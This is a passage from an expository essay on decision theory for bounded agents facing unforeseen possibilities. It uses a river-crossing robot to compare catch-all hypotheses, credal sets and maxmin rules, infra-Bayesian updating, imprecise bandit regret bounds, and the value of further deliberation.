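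The theorem shows that consistent preferences can include a value for the indescribable, but it doesn't determine which value an agent should adopt. The axioms allow any number for u(*x*) and leave the probability of *x* just as unconstrained. Karni and Vierø's theory allows the probability of further surprises to fall or rise after a discovery. They note that each newly mapped region of the Earth left less to explore, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up new questions.

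Another problem is that *x* has the same utility whichever action leads to it. Meeting the flood on the bridge and meeting it on the road are both unlisted consequences, so they would get the same value and the gap of 120 would disappear. The robot could still prefer the detour, but only if it thought crossing was more likely to lead to something unlisted.

### Deferring to a more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson also give the catch-all a column, but they let each option have its own value in it. Their catch-all is *subjective*, meaning that it stands only for possibilities the agent suspects it has left out, and an agent who suspects nothing has no such column. It does not stand for every other way the world might be, which they doubt an agent could conceive of.

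They illustrate this with solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed, and its side effects are mostly unknown. A policy-maker might prefer it to doing nothing under every possibility she can list and still decide against it. Her decision is consistent with maximizing expected utility if the catch-all is probable enough, and the proposal bad enough under it, to outweigh the proposal's advantages under the listed possibilities. Someone who knew her other credences and utilities could infer from her refusal roughly how bad she thinks the unlisted outcomes would be.

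That inference doesn't help the policy-maker decide. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that there is no rational basis for making some decisions. Her best-known example is the decision to have a child. If people can learn what parenthood is like only by becoming parents, someone still deciding cannot know the value of one of the main outcomes.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept that such experiences can be radically new. They describe them as cases of *awareness growth*, in which a person comes to consider possibilities that they had not considered before. For example, a new parent might discover a kind of tiredness that still lets them function reasonably well. But Steele and Stefánsson deny that expecting such discoveries makes rational choice impossible. They suggest that the agent should ask how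 someone just like it, but aware of more, would value each outcome. Where it isn't sure, it should take the average:

u(*a*, none) = P(*v*₁) × *v*₁(*a*, none) + … + P(*v*ₙ) × *v*ₙ(*a*, none)

Here *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the valuations the agent thinks it might have once its awareness has grown. If the robot thinks it is equally likely to value crossing at −200 or at 0 then, it should value crossing at −100 now.

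Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar rule for credences with a Dutch book. Suppose someone planning a trip to the beach gives a credence of 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud, and 0.2 to some kind of weather they have left out. They are certain that, once they realize what they left out, their credence that the day will be neither sunny nor cloudy will rise to 0.5. A bookmaker can buy a bet on that possibility from the traveler for 0.20 today and sell it back for 0.50 later. The traveler loses 0.30 whatever the weather, and could have predicted this loss.

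The rule for values applies only if the agent expects to become more aware without changing in any way that makes it a worse judge, and has probabilities for what it will then think. In its simple form, the rule also assumes that the agent's credences in the listed hypotheses and the catch-all will stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that the rule may rarely apply. A robot that the river sweeps away will never become more aware, so it would have to imagine what someone watching from the bank would conclude.

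Steele and Stefánsson suggest using similar past decisions as evidence for these predictions. Simon Grant and John Quiggin had proposed something similar for environmental interventions, and concluded that the unexpected is always bad. Steele and Stefánsson would use narrower classes of decisions, which could support less pessimistic conclusions. In career changes, for instance, surprises might be moderately good about as often as they are moderately bad. They consider Karni and Vierø's approach, which values the catch-all by the agent's general attitude to the unknown, a "far last resort".

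Their reply to Paul establishes that an agent can have an expected value for an outcome without being able to describe it. For example, people choose film festivals partly in the hope of finding kinds of film they have never heard of. But the rule can't correct the probabilities the agent puts into it. The robot got an expected value of −100 because it thought −200 and 0 were equally likely, and without a record of earlier river crossings it has little reason to choose those numbers.

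### Valuing the unforeseen by what it resembles

Bordley proposed estimating the missing payoff from the other payoffs in the table. The agent lists, in order of importance, the features of events that affect its utilities. It then matches an unforeseen event with the foreseen events that share as many of these features with it as possible, starting from the top of the list. Each option's value under the unforeseen event is its average value under the matching events.

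Suppose the feature that matters most to the robot is whether the bridge will hold. A burst log jam would sweep the bridge away, so it matches "Bridge weak", where crossing is worth −50 and the detour 60. Crossing is then worth 70 − 120*c* and the detour stays at 60, so the detour becomes the better option once *c* exceeds 1/12. This threshold is very close to the 1/13 that the stipulated payoffs give, but partly by luck, because the similarity rule overrates crossing by 50 and the detour by 40, and these errors almost cancel out.

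Here, the rule has the same effect as raising the credence that the bridge is weak. If *c* is 0.10, the credence in "weak" rises to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, and the credence in "sound" falls to 0.72, just below the 11/15 required for crossing. Bordley suggested that people who seem to exaggerate the probability of a danger may sometimes be allowing for unforeseen events with similar consequences.

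The robot has to choose before it knows what the unforeseen event is, so it needs a probability that the event will resemble a weak bridge. If it expects the event to resemble both hypotheses equally, the averages are 25 for crossing and 60 for the detour, and the preferred option changes only at *c* = 2/9, or about 0.22. Bordley also assumed that an event resembling nothing on the list would be worth the same under every option. Such events therefore don't affect the choice, and the rule works best for mild surprises.

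Bordley concluded that a bettor who allows for an unknown catch can have reason to refuse both sides of a bet, which affects the case for a single probability function. Suppose a stranger offers a bet on either side of a fair coin, to win 1.10 or lose 1. Each side seems to be worth 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. But if the bettor gives a credence of 0.02 to some unknown catch that would cost them 5 whichever side they took, each bet is worth 0.98 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 5 = −0.051, so they should refuse both.

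Dutch book arguments assume that an agent will take one side of any bet at a suitable price. Bordley concluded that they do not apply when unforeseen events are possible, but he did not think this refuted Bayesian decision theory. The suspicious bettor refuses both sides of a bet despite having ordinary credences and maximizing expected utility, so refusing both sides doesn't show that someone lacks a probability. Such refusals do weaken the argument from sure loss, since real bets do not always pay out as agreed. They do not affect the arguments about closeness to the truth, which do not depend on betting.

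### Evidence that the catch-all cannot predict

Philosophers of science have long objected that a catch-all gives no definite probability to any evidence. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) traces this objection through several decades of work. Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability, and Richard Bradley asked on what basis anyone could assign a probability to possibilities they know nothing about. "Some other theory is true" doesn't predict what an experiment should show, so no one can compare it with the results as they could a specific theory.

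When the river suddenly stopped rising, the robot without a catch-all learned nothing, because it gave this observation a probability of 0.05 under both "sound" and "weak". Now suppose it has a catch-all and starts with *c* = 0.05. If it gives the observation a probability of 0.5 under the catch-all, *c* rises to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0475), or about 0.34, and the robot takes the detour. If it gives the observation a probability of 0.01 instead, *c* falls to about 0.01, and the robot crosses. With the stipulated payoffs, the robot takes the detour if this probability is above about 0.08 and crosses if it is below. The catch-all lets the robot respond to a surprise, but the robot has to decide how probable the observation is under a hypothesis with no stated content.

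De Canson replies that people can know a good deal about a possibility without being able to specify it. In her main example, someone who has only ever thought of novels and poetry receives a wrapped book. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that the book is neither. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may reasonably expect that the right theory is not yet on the list. A robot whose lists of hypotheses had often turned out to be too short would have the same kind of evidence.

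She adds that many ordinary hypotheses are no easier to assess than catch-alls. Someone with no training in physics may know the names of two rival theories but have no idea what either predicts. If propositions with unclear probabilities were unacceptable, Bayesians would have to give up far more than catch-alls. This seems to be a sound defence of using catch-alls, but her examples support rough judgments such as "probably neither", while the robot has to know whether a likelihood is closer to 0.07 or 0.09.

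### Awareness growth as refinement

De Canson also argues that orthodox Bayesians must include a catch-all, whether or not they want to prepare for future discoveries. In their framework, an agent that entertains a proposition must also entertain its negation. "The bridge is sound or weak" is not a necessary truth, so the robot must also entertain its negation, which is the catch-all.

On this basis, de Canson proposes the *refinement view*, on which awareness grows only by dividing propositions the agent already has. Most philosophers agree that the recipient of the book would split "poetry" in two by coming to distinguish prose poems from poems in verse. But learning that short stories exist looks different, because a book of stories is neither a novel nor poetry. Steele and Stefánsson model such a discovery as an expansion of the agent's possibilities, unless the agent had anticipated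 it. On the refinement view, it splits "other" into "stories" and "something else again". Similarly, when the robot first thinks of a log jam, it divides "neither sound nor weak" into "log jam" and "none of the three".

The view specifies which propositions the robot has after the discovery, but not what its credences in them should be. Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that the old credences should keep their ratios, is a separate and disputed claim.

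An agent convinced that "sound" and "weak" exhaust the possibilities would have no catch-all to divide. It never considers the catch-all, which is different from giving it a credence of zero. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013), an economics paper, supports this distinction with a framework that separates being unaware of an event from giving it zero probability, and shows that the two can lead to different choices. De Canson answers that the convinced agent has mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one. She considers this part of an older problem, which is that orthodox Bayesianism requires agents to recognize every necessary truth and every logical relation between their propositions.

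This answer is less reassuring for an embedded agent, which can never meet that requirement. But adding a catch-all doesn't require unlimited reasoning. A robot that can represent "sound or weak" can also represent "neither sound nor weak", so a designer could build the extra column into every table. The formula is the same whether that column covers every other possibility, as de Canson thinks, or only what the robot suspects it has missed, as Steele and Stefánsson prefer.

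De Canson's defence allows the robot to have coherent credences that add up to one without implying that its list is complete, and to respond to evidence against the whole list. But her argument is about belief, and coherence does not determine which numbers to act on. Given the stipulated payoffs, a robot with *c* = 0.05 crosses and one with *c* = 0.10 takes the detour, though both are coherent. If the gap between the options were 1,000 instead of 120, the first robot should take the detour too. Similarly, the book's recipient can be confident that the present is neither a novel nor poetry and still have no idea whether they will enjoy it.

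De Canson thinks one departure from orthodoxy is worth exploring, which is to give the catch-all a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Several critics of catch-alls already do this for ordinary propositions when the evidence is poor.

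## Sets of probabilities and the best guaranteed outcome

So far the robot has assigned a credence of exactly 0.8 to the bridge being sound. Its evidence might be only a glance at the railings and a vague memory of other bridges, which could make "sound" more likely than "weak" without favoring 0.8 over 0.7. When an agent has no grounds to assign a single probability, economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight. One response is for the agent to keep every probability that its evidence allows and use all of them to choose.

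### Credal sets and the maxmin rule

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that together represent an agent's beliefs. Theorists usually require it to be convex, so that it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed, so that it contains its boundary. When there are only two possibilities, such a set is an interval of probabilities. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) traces the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the general theory to the statistician Peter Walley.

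The *lower expectation* of an option *a* is the smallest expected value it has under any distribution P in the credal set C:

LE(*a*) = min { EU_P(*a*) : P in C }

*Maxmin expected utility* is the rule of taking the option with the highest lower expectation. Suppose the robot's evidence shows only that the probability *p* that the bridge is sound lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Crossing has an expected utility of 150*p* − 50, which ranges from 40 to 85. The detour has a utility of 60 and staying has a utility of 30, whatever *p* is. The lower expectations are therefore 40, 60 and 30, so the robot takes the detour. A more permissive rule would discard only options that some other option beats under every distribution. It would rule out staying but allow either crossing or the detour.

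The best-known motivation for credal sets comes from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather draw from the first urn whether they are betting on red or black. No single probability explains this preference, because red and black would both need a probability below 0.5 in the second urn. But if an agent's credal set for red in that urn runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 is 0.3 on either color, compared with 0.5 in the first urn.

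The agent can do better in the second urn by tossing a fair coin to pick its color. The bet is then worth 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, where *p* is the probability of red, so the unknown proportions no longer matter. For an agent with a single distribution, a mixture of two bets is never worth more than the better of them. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler made this preference for hedging an axiom in 1989. Under it, an agent that is indifferent between two options never ranks a mixture of them below either one. They also weakened the usual independence condition so that it covers only mixing with an option whose result is certain. An agent satisfies their axioms exactly when it acts as if it maximizes a lower expectation over some credal set. The axioms don't determine which distributions are in the set, just as Karni and Vierø's don't determine the value for the unforeseen.

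The robot's interval covers only "sound" and "weak". If it admits the unlisted column as well, the result depends on how much probability that column may have. With the stipulated payoffs, the lower expectations are:

| Option | No unlisted column | Unlisted column up to 0.1 | Unlisted column unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 40 | 26 | −100 |
| Detour | 60 | 56 | 20 |
| Stay | 30 | 30 | 30 |

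With no bound, the worst distribution for both crossing and the detour puts all the probability on the log jam. The robot therefore stays on the bank, but only because the table lists a guaranteed payoff of 30 there. If the robot had to allow that an unlisted event might leave it with −100 whichever option it chose, all three lower expectations would be −100 and the rule would not favor any option.

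### A bet against a predictor

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb argues for credal sets with a bet on one of two yes-no questions, each with a 1/2 probability of the answer "yes". Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and the bettor, chooses which question to ask. The bettor can bet on "yes", bet on "no", or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

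Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no bearing on whether the right answer is "yes". Each bet seems to be worth 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so he always accepts. If the two answers are independent, Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time he would get one or both wrong, and Omega asks him one of those. His true expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 a round. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, although Bob still wins one round in four and is sure to lose only over a long run.

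Ingrid, the other bettor, has a credal set containing every distribution Bob might have held, including every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. In one of these distributions, Omega asks a question whose answer is "no" whenever there is one, and betting "yes" on both questions then has an expected payoff of −0.475. Betting on only one question is slightly worse, because Omega could ask it exactly when she would lose, which gives an expected payoff of −0.5. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution, so she declines.

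Bob can also avoid losing while keeping his assumption about causes, though Gelb claims he would have to give it up and accept an odd picture of the world. He can go on believing that his bet doesn't alter the answer to either question, and suspect only that a prediction of his bet affects which question he gets. If he gives credence *q* to Omega choosing against him and otherwise expects a random choice, the bet is worth 0.05 − 0.525*q*, and he declines once *q* is above about 0.095. He needs a hypothesis in which the question depends on the true answers and on his own likely response. He couldn't work out in detail how a cleverer agent chooses the question, but he can form a rough version of this hypothesis.

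Ingrid's set protects her only because she thought to let Omega's choice of question vary. If it had never occurred to her that anyone was picking the questions, she would have bet like Bob. And if she had a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she could use it to pick "yes" or "no". She would then be right half the time on any question, and betting would guarantee her 0.05. The example therefore strongly supports worst-case choice against an opponent who can foresee everything the agent does, but gives it less support elsewhere.

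### Hypotheses that leave things open

Ingrid reasons by the rules of *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020 for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world. Each hypothesis in the framework is a credal set. Kosoy gave an example in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, using a world made of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis could be that every even-numbered bit is 0. Its credal set contains every distribution that gives this claim a probability of one, whatever probabilities the distribution assigns to the odd-numbered bits. The hypothesis is true if the even-numbered bits are all 0, even if no computer could produce the odd-numbered ones.

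If a Bayesian averaged the distributions in the set, the result would be a single distribution that also assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. A Bayesian agent can only use hypotheses it has the resources to compute, so Kosoy describes it as dogmatically believing that the whole world is simple enough for it to compute. The robot's partial hypothesis might be "The bridge holds whenever the water is below the painted mark", which makes no claim about what the river will do. A small agent can store that hypothesis, and it can be true even if the world is far too large for the agent to describe.

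The agent then puts an ordinary prior over its partial hypotheses. If hypothesis *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and credal set Cᵢ, the value of an option is

V(*a*) = *w*₁ × min { EU_P(*a*) : P in C₁ } + … + *w*ₙ × min { EU_P(*a*) : P in Cₙ }

The agent averages across hypotheses and assumes the worst case within each one. Kosoy explains that if the world satisfies one of the hypotheses, the agent can learn this and exploit it. If every credal set contains a single distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

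### When learning widens the set

The obvious way for an agent with a credal set to learn is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, but this can have strange results.

Suppose the robot does have good evidence for a probability of exactly 0.8 that the bridge is sound. An engineer wired a lamp beside the bridge to show green if the bridge is sound and red if it is weak. Someone may since have swapped the wires, which would reverse the colors. The robot has no idea how likely this is, so the probability *r* of a swap can be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the condition of the bridge. Before the robot looks at the lamp, crossing is worth 70 under every distribution in its set, and it plans to cross.

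The lamp is green. By Bayes' rule,

P(sound | green) = 0.8(1 − *r*) / [0.8(1 − *r*) + 0.2*r*]

This is 1 if *r* is 0, and 0 if *r* is 1. A red lamp would also have left the robot with every probability from 0 to 1. Philosophers and statisticians call it *dilation* when an agent's interval for a proposition widens whatever the outcome of an observation. The wide interval may be a fair description of evidence whose meaning the robot doesn't know, but the robot's next choice is harder to defend. The lower expectation of crossing has fallen to −50, so the robot takes the detour, worth 60. It could have foreseen that it would abandon its plan whichever color it saw. Before looking, it would have given up as much as 10 to have someone cover the lamp.

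The problem comes from combining worst-case reasoning with ordinary conditioning. If the wires are swapped, crossing on green is worse for the robot and crossing on red is better, so a plan to cross on either color is hedged against a swap. Once the robot sees green, it stops considering the red case and loses the hedge. Kosoy says on AXRP that an agent with plain credal sets can avoid this only by fixing its whole policy in advance and sticking to it.

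### Carrying the other branch along

Infra-Bayesianism repairs the inconsistency by adding two numbers to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, which reports the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind and finds it better than a Bayesian one in the worst case, set out a version for finitely many outcomes. Their basic object is an *affine measure*, a pair (λμ, *b*) in which μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and *b* is an offset. It assigns a payoff function *f* the value

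λ × E_μ[*f*] + *b*

where E_μ[*f*] is the expected value of *f* under μ. A set of these pairs takes the place of the credal set, and the lower expectation is the smallest value that any pair in it gives.

When the agent observes an event L, it changes each pair in two steps. It keeps only the part of λμ in which L happens, without scaling that part back up. It then adds to *b* the value that its plan would have earned in the part that L rules out:

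(λμ, *b*) → (λμL, *b* + λ × E_μ[(1 − L) × *g*])

Here L is 1 where the event happens and 0 elsewhere, and *g* is the payoff from following the plan. Finally, the agent rescales the set so that a sure payoff of 0 has the value 0 and a sure payoff of 1 has the value 1. This affects every option in the same way, so their ranking doesn't change. With a single distribution, the procedure gives the same result as Bayes' rule.

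At the lamp, the robot starts with λ = 1 and *b* = 0 for every *r*, and it plans to cross on either color. If the wires are as the engineer left them, a red lamp means that the bridge is weak. That branch has a probability of 0.2, and crossing there would have cost 50, so the offset is −10. If the wires are swapped, a red lamp means that the bridge is sound, and the offset is 0.8 × 100 = 80. (Aryal and colleagues do not allow negative offsets. Adding 50 to every payoff in the table would remove them and change no choice.)

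| After a green lamp | Wires correct | Wires swapped | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 80 − 10 = 70 | −10 + 80 = 70 | 70 |
| Detour | 48 − 10 = 38 | 12 + 80 = 92 | 38 |

Other values of *r* fall between these two columns. The robot crosses as planned and has no reason to pay for a cover on the lamp.

Even with the offset, the robot's probability that the bridge is sound still dilates to the whole interval from 0 to 1 after the green light, but this no longer makes the robot abandon its plan. The drawback is that the robot's belief state now depends on its payoffs and on what it would have done if the lamp had been red, whereas a Bayesian's posterior depends on neither.

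Some people will not want an agent to take account of a branch it knows did not happen. In Kosoy's example, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks for 100 dollars, and on tails, it gives a million dollars to anyone who would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 499,950 dollars, but after the coin has landed heads, paying just loses 100 dollars. Kosoy counts it as a success that an infra-Bayesian agent would pay. A critic who thinks the agent should refuse has the same reason to object to the offset at the lamp.

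Worst-case reasoning also lets the framework handle predictors in an unusual way. In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take one closed box or take it together with a second box that holds 1,000 dollars. The closed box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and is otherwise empty. Since the agent can't model such a predictor in detail, Kosoy leaves the prediction completely open and stipulates that a false prediction would give the agent infinite utility. The agent never observes a false prediction, so its experience can't contradict the stipulation. Because a false prediction is never the worst case, the worst case for taking one box is a million dollars and the worst case for taking both is 1,000, so the agent takes one. Kosoy says the infinite utility follows naturally if an empty credal set represents an impossible event, since the minimum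 over an empty set is infinity. The method fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero, as in a version of the problem where the box is transparent and the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing it full.

### Learning which guarantee is available

An agent that assumes the worst within each hypothesis still has to find out which hypothesis is true. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that it can do so fairly quickly in one setting. A *bandit* problem is a repeated choice between options called *arms*. In the classical version, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. Kosoy instead gives each arm a fixed credal set over outcomes, which the agent does not know. In every round, the agent picks an arm, an adversary who can see the whole history picks any distribution from that arm's set, and the agent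 sees an outcome drawn from that distribution.

One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighborhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, some to the beach and some to the cinema. The city can learn this average, but no stable distribution describes how the trips divide, which depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. The true hypothesis fixes the average total and lets the adversary choose the division.

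*Regret* is the shortfall between what an agent got and what a stated alternative would have given it. Kosoy's alternative is an agent that knows every arm's credal set from the start and always takes the arm with the best guaranteed expected reward. Over *N* rounds,

Regret = *N* × (highest lower expectation of any arm) − (expected total reward against the worst permitted adversary)

Her algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that still fit the data. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the list. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the adversary will do under it. If the optimism is mistaken, the agent learns this from the outcomes.

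Kosoy proved that the regret grows no faster than the square root of *N*, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the bound on this average to roughly a tenth. The regret bound holds for each hypothesis in the class separately and uses no prior, so Kosoy remarks in her note *linear infra bayesian bandits* that the result isn't Bayesian in any non-trivial sense. She and Appel later improved the bound slightly in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

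The robot can meet this benchmark and still earn less than it could. Suppose it crosses the river every day and knows that the probability of a sound bridge is always between 0.6 and 0.9. Its best guarantee is 60, from the detour. If the probability is 0.9 every day, taking the bridge would earn 85, so a robot that always takes the detour gives up 25 a day but has no regret by this measure. Kosoy calls her notion of regret weaker than the usual one and presents this as the trade-off for assuming so little about the adversary.

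The theorem also doesn't cover this simple version of the bridge. It requires each hypothesis to fix certain averages exactly and leave the rest free, as the traffic example does, but an interval such as 0.6 to 0.9 for a single yes-or-no outcome doesn't fix any average exactly. Kosoy reports that hypotheses which only limit the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. Even for permitted hypotheses, the regret bound grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown parameters, and without limit as the constraints come close to only touching the edge of the range of possible outcomes. Bandits also have no lasting state, so a bad choice in one round never damages the options in the next. Kosoy hoped others would extend the work to settings where a bad choice can damage later options.

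Her analysis ignored how much computation the learner needs, which an embedded agent can't do. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a learner achieves the same square-root growth in time polynomial in the size of the problem. In this case, rewards are linear, arms and outcomes fill simple round regions, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. They also showed that several small generalizations are *NP-hard*, which means that a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

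### Missing probability as ignorance

AIXI already has something like a credal set built in, because some of its programs stop producing output, which leaves its probabilities adding up to less than one. The usual interpretation treats the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument for equating the two, and suggest that the missing probability may represent ignorance about what comes next. Under this interpretation, AIXI's belief ν corresponds to the credal set of all distributions that give every event at least the probability that ν gives it.

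To value a prospect under such a belief, they use a *Choquet integral*. For a utility function *f* that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(*f* ≥ *b*) d*b*, with *b* running from 0 to infinity

For each level *b*, the agent takes the probability that its utility will be at least *b*, and it adds these probabilities over all levels. The result is the expected value for an ordinary probability distribution, and the lower expectation over the credal set when some probability is missing.

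Suppose AIXI gives a probability of 0.5 to an outcome worth 10 and 0.3 to an outcome worth 4, leaving 0.2 of the probability missing. Its utility is certain to be at least 4, which contributes 4 × 1 = 4. The levels between 4 and 10 contribute 6 × 0.5 = 3, because only the better outcome reaches them. The total is 7, the same as if the missing 0.2 had gone to the worse outcome. If the agent treated the missing 0.2 as the probability of death and valued death at 0, the prospect would be worth 6.2. If it rescaled the two known probabilities to sum to 1, the prospect would be worth 7.75.

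Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral reproduces AIXI's standard value whenever rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible, because the agent then gets 0 forever in the worst continuation, just as it would if it were dead. When the worst reward is above 0, treating the end of the interaction as death or as ignorance gives different values. In their example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction first. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, starting from 1/2. If the end is death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If the end is ignorance and the smallest possible reward is 1, the integral for always taking action 2 is 4/3, so the agent takes the risky action. How cautious a worst-case rule is therefore depends on how bad an outcome it allows.

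A technical advantage of the ignorance interpretation is that, under suitable conditions, a program can compute ever better approximations of the Choquet value from below. This isn't true in general of values that treat the end of the interaction as death. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that the interpretation does not by itself justify pessimism. An agent that accepts that 0.2 of its probability is unassigned still needs a reason to assign it to the worst outcome, and they think a well-argued way of rescaling the probabilities might be better.

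The justification for the rule has to come from what the agent wants. If the true distribution is in the credal set, the agent's expected utility is at least the lower expectation it calculated, and Aryal and colleagues value the rule for this guarantee. An optimistic rule gives no such guarantee. Omega steers towards the worst case, so against Omega the agent can hope for little more than the guarantee. The river doesn't respond to the robot's choice of route, so there the guarantee has to be weighed against the higher average that the robot may be giving up.

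### Edges and omissions

A robot that could not justify a credence of 0.8 may be no better able to justify an interval from 0.6 to 0.9. Under the maxmin rule, the robot crosses rather than taking the detour only if the interval's lower edge is above 11/15, or about 0.73. With an interval from 0.75 to 0.9, for example, crossing has a lower expectation of 62.5, so the robot crosses. The upper edge makes no difference, so the decision still depends on a single number that the evidence doesn't settle.

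How much this matters varies from case to case. Once the robot has set the lower edge at 0.6, it chooses the detour for any limit below 0.75 on the unlisted column's probability. It doesn't need a precise judgment about the log jam, whereas the robot with a single credence of 0.8 changed its choice when the catch-all reached 1/13. Partial hypotheses can also have edges that nobody picked as numbers. In the traffic example, the set is wide where the model makes no claim about how the trips divide, and exact where it fixes their total. But an infra-Bayesian agent has to weight its partial hypotheses with single numbers that its evidence may not support. Kosoy's bandit theorem avoids these weights only by restricting which hypotheses the agent can consider.

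The other objection is that the credal set may leave out the truth. An interval for "sound" and "weak", however wide, gives no probability to a log jam. The robot with the interval from 0.6 to 0.9 takes the detour, which is better than crossing if the jam bursts, but it chose the detour without considering the jam. Kosoy and Pathak state explicitly that their learner knows a class of hypotheses that contains the true one, but they no longer require the true hypothesis to be complete. This helps an agent smaller than its world because it makes realizability easier to satisfy, but the guarantee still depends on realizability.

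The agent could make sure its hypotheses include the truth by adding one that allows anything at all. Suppose the robot gives this hypothesis a weight of 0.05 and assumes the worst outcome under every option is −100. Crossing is then worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 100 = 33, the detour 52 and staying 23.5. The new hypothesis multiplies every option's original value by 0.95 and subtracts 5, so it can't change the choice. The same is true for any weight below one. To change the choice, an added hypothesis has to treat the options differently, for example by allowing the river to do anything while the bank stays dry, and the robot must already have thought of that difference to add it.

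## Judging the procedure over many choices

So far, the robot's choice has depended on numbers that its evidence doesn't settle, such as its credence in the catch-all or the lower edge of an interval. Even with those numbers, it might not have time to work out the best option. On a third view, its designers can require it to use a good procedure, which they can judge by how well it does over many choices. Nobody can fairly require a bounded agent to make the right choice every time, because no machine of its size could do that.

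The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who introduced the term *bounded rationality*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one that has only the information and computing power that real organisms have. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished *type I rationality*, which means maximizing expected utility, from *type II rationality*, which also takes into account the resources used in deliberating. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, extended the standard to the agent's whole program.

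### When to stop thinking

By Good's second standard, thinking is one more thing the agent can do, with a cost and an expected benefit:

Value of thinking = (expected value of the best option afterwards) − (value of the best option now) − (cost of the delay)

The agent should keep thinking only while the expected net benefit of doing so is positive. Suppose the robot could find out for certain whether the bridge is sound. It would cross if so and take the detour if not, for an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. Without the information, its best option is crossing, worth 70. The information is therefore worth 92 − 70 = 22, and the robot should act at once if getting it would lower its payoff by more than 22.

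Partial information is worth less. Suppose the robot waits to hear whether the bridge creaks. With the likelihoods used earlier, it will hear a creak with probability 0.2 and take the detour, which is worth 60. Otherwise, its credence in a sound bridge rises to 0.9 and crossing is worth 85. The average is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 85 = 80, so listening is worth 10. For an agent with a single probability function, the value of such information is never negative. As Wheeler explains in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Bayesian lore holds that a rational agent never turns down free information. The robot broke this principle when it used a set of probabilities and was willing to pay for a cover on the lamp.

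Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the average number of steps in an optimal deliberation is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. If each step costs the robot 2, it should take at most 11 steps on average. A single deliberation can last much longer, because the results may keep cancelling out and the cost of earlier steps is no reason to stop. The total cost of the steps can therefore exceed what the decision was worth.

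The figure of 22 leaves out the unlisted column. If the robot included that column, with the stipulated payoffs and a credence of 0.1, its best option would be the detour, worth 56. Knowing which column it was in would raise this to 0.72 × 100 + 0.18 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 85.8, so perfect information would be worth 29.8. With these numbers, a robot that hasn't thought of the log jam undervalues thinking. It can't correct the error, because it has no way to calculate what it would gain by thinking of something new.

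Working out how long to think also takes thought, so *Selecting Computations* evaluates approximations that need little computation. The simplest compares acting now with taking exactly one more step, but this rule tends to stop too early. Suppose a crude test gives a warning with probability 0.3 if the bridge is sound and 0.4 if it is weak. One warning lowers the robot's credence in a sound bridge from 0.8 to 0.75, which still favors crossing, so a single test is worth nothing. Two warnings would lower it to 0.69 and make the robot take the detour, so a pair of tests is worth 0.64. Under the one-step rule, the robot skips the first test and so never reaches the second, even if testing takes very little time.

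A better rule would take more computation to apply. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that an agent can be optimal at one level only by doing a lot of computation at the level above. If the agent already reasons well, perfect control of its reasoning would probably leave it worse off than no control, because it would use more computation to reach the same answer.

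### The best program for the machine

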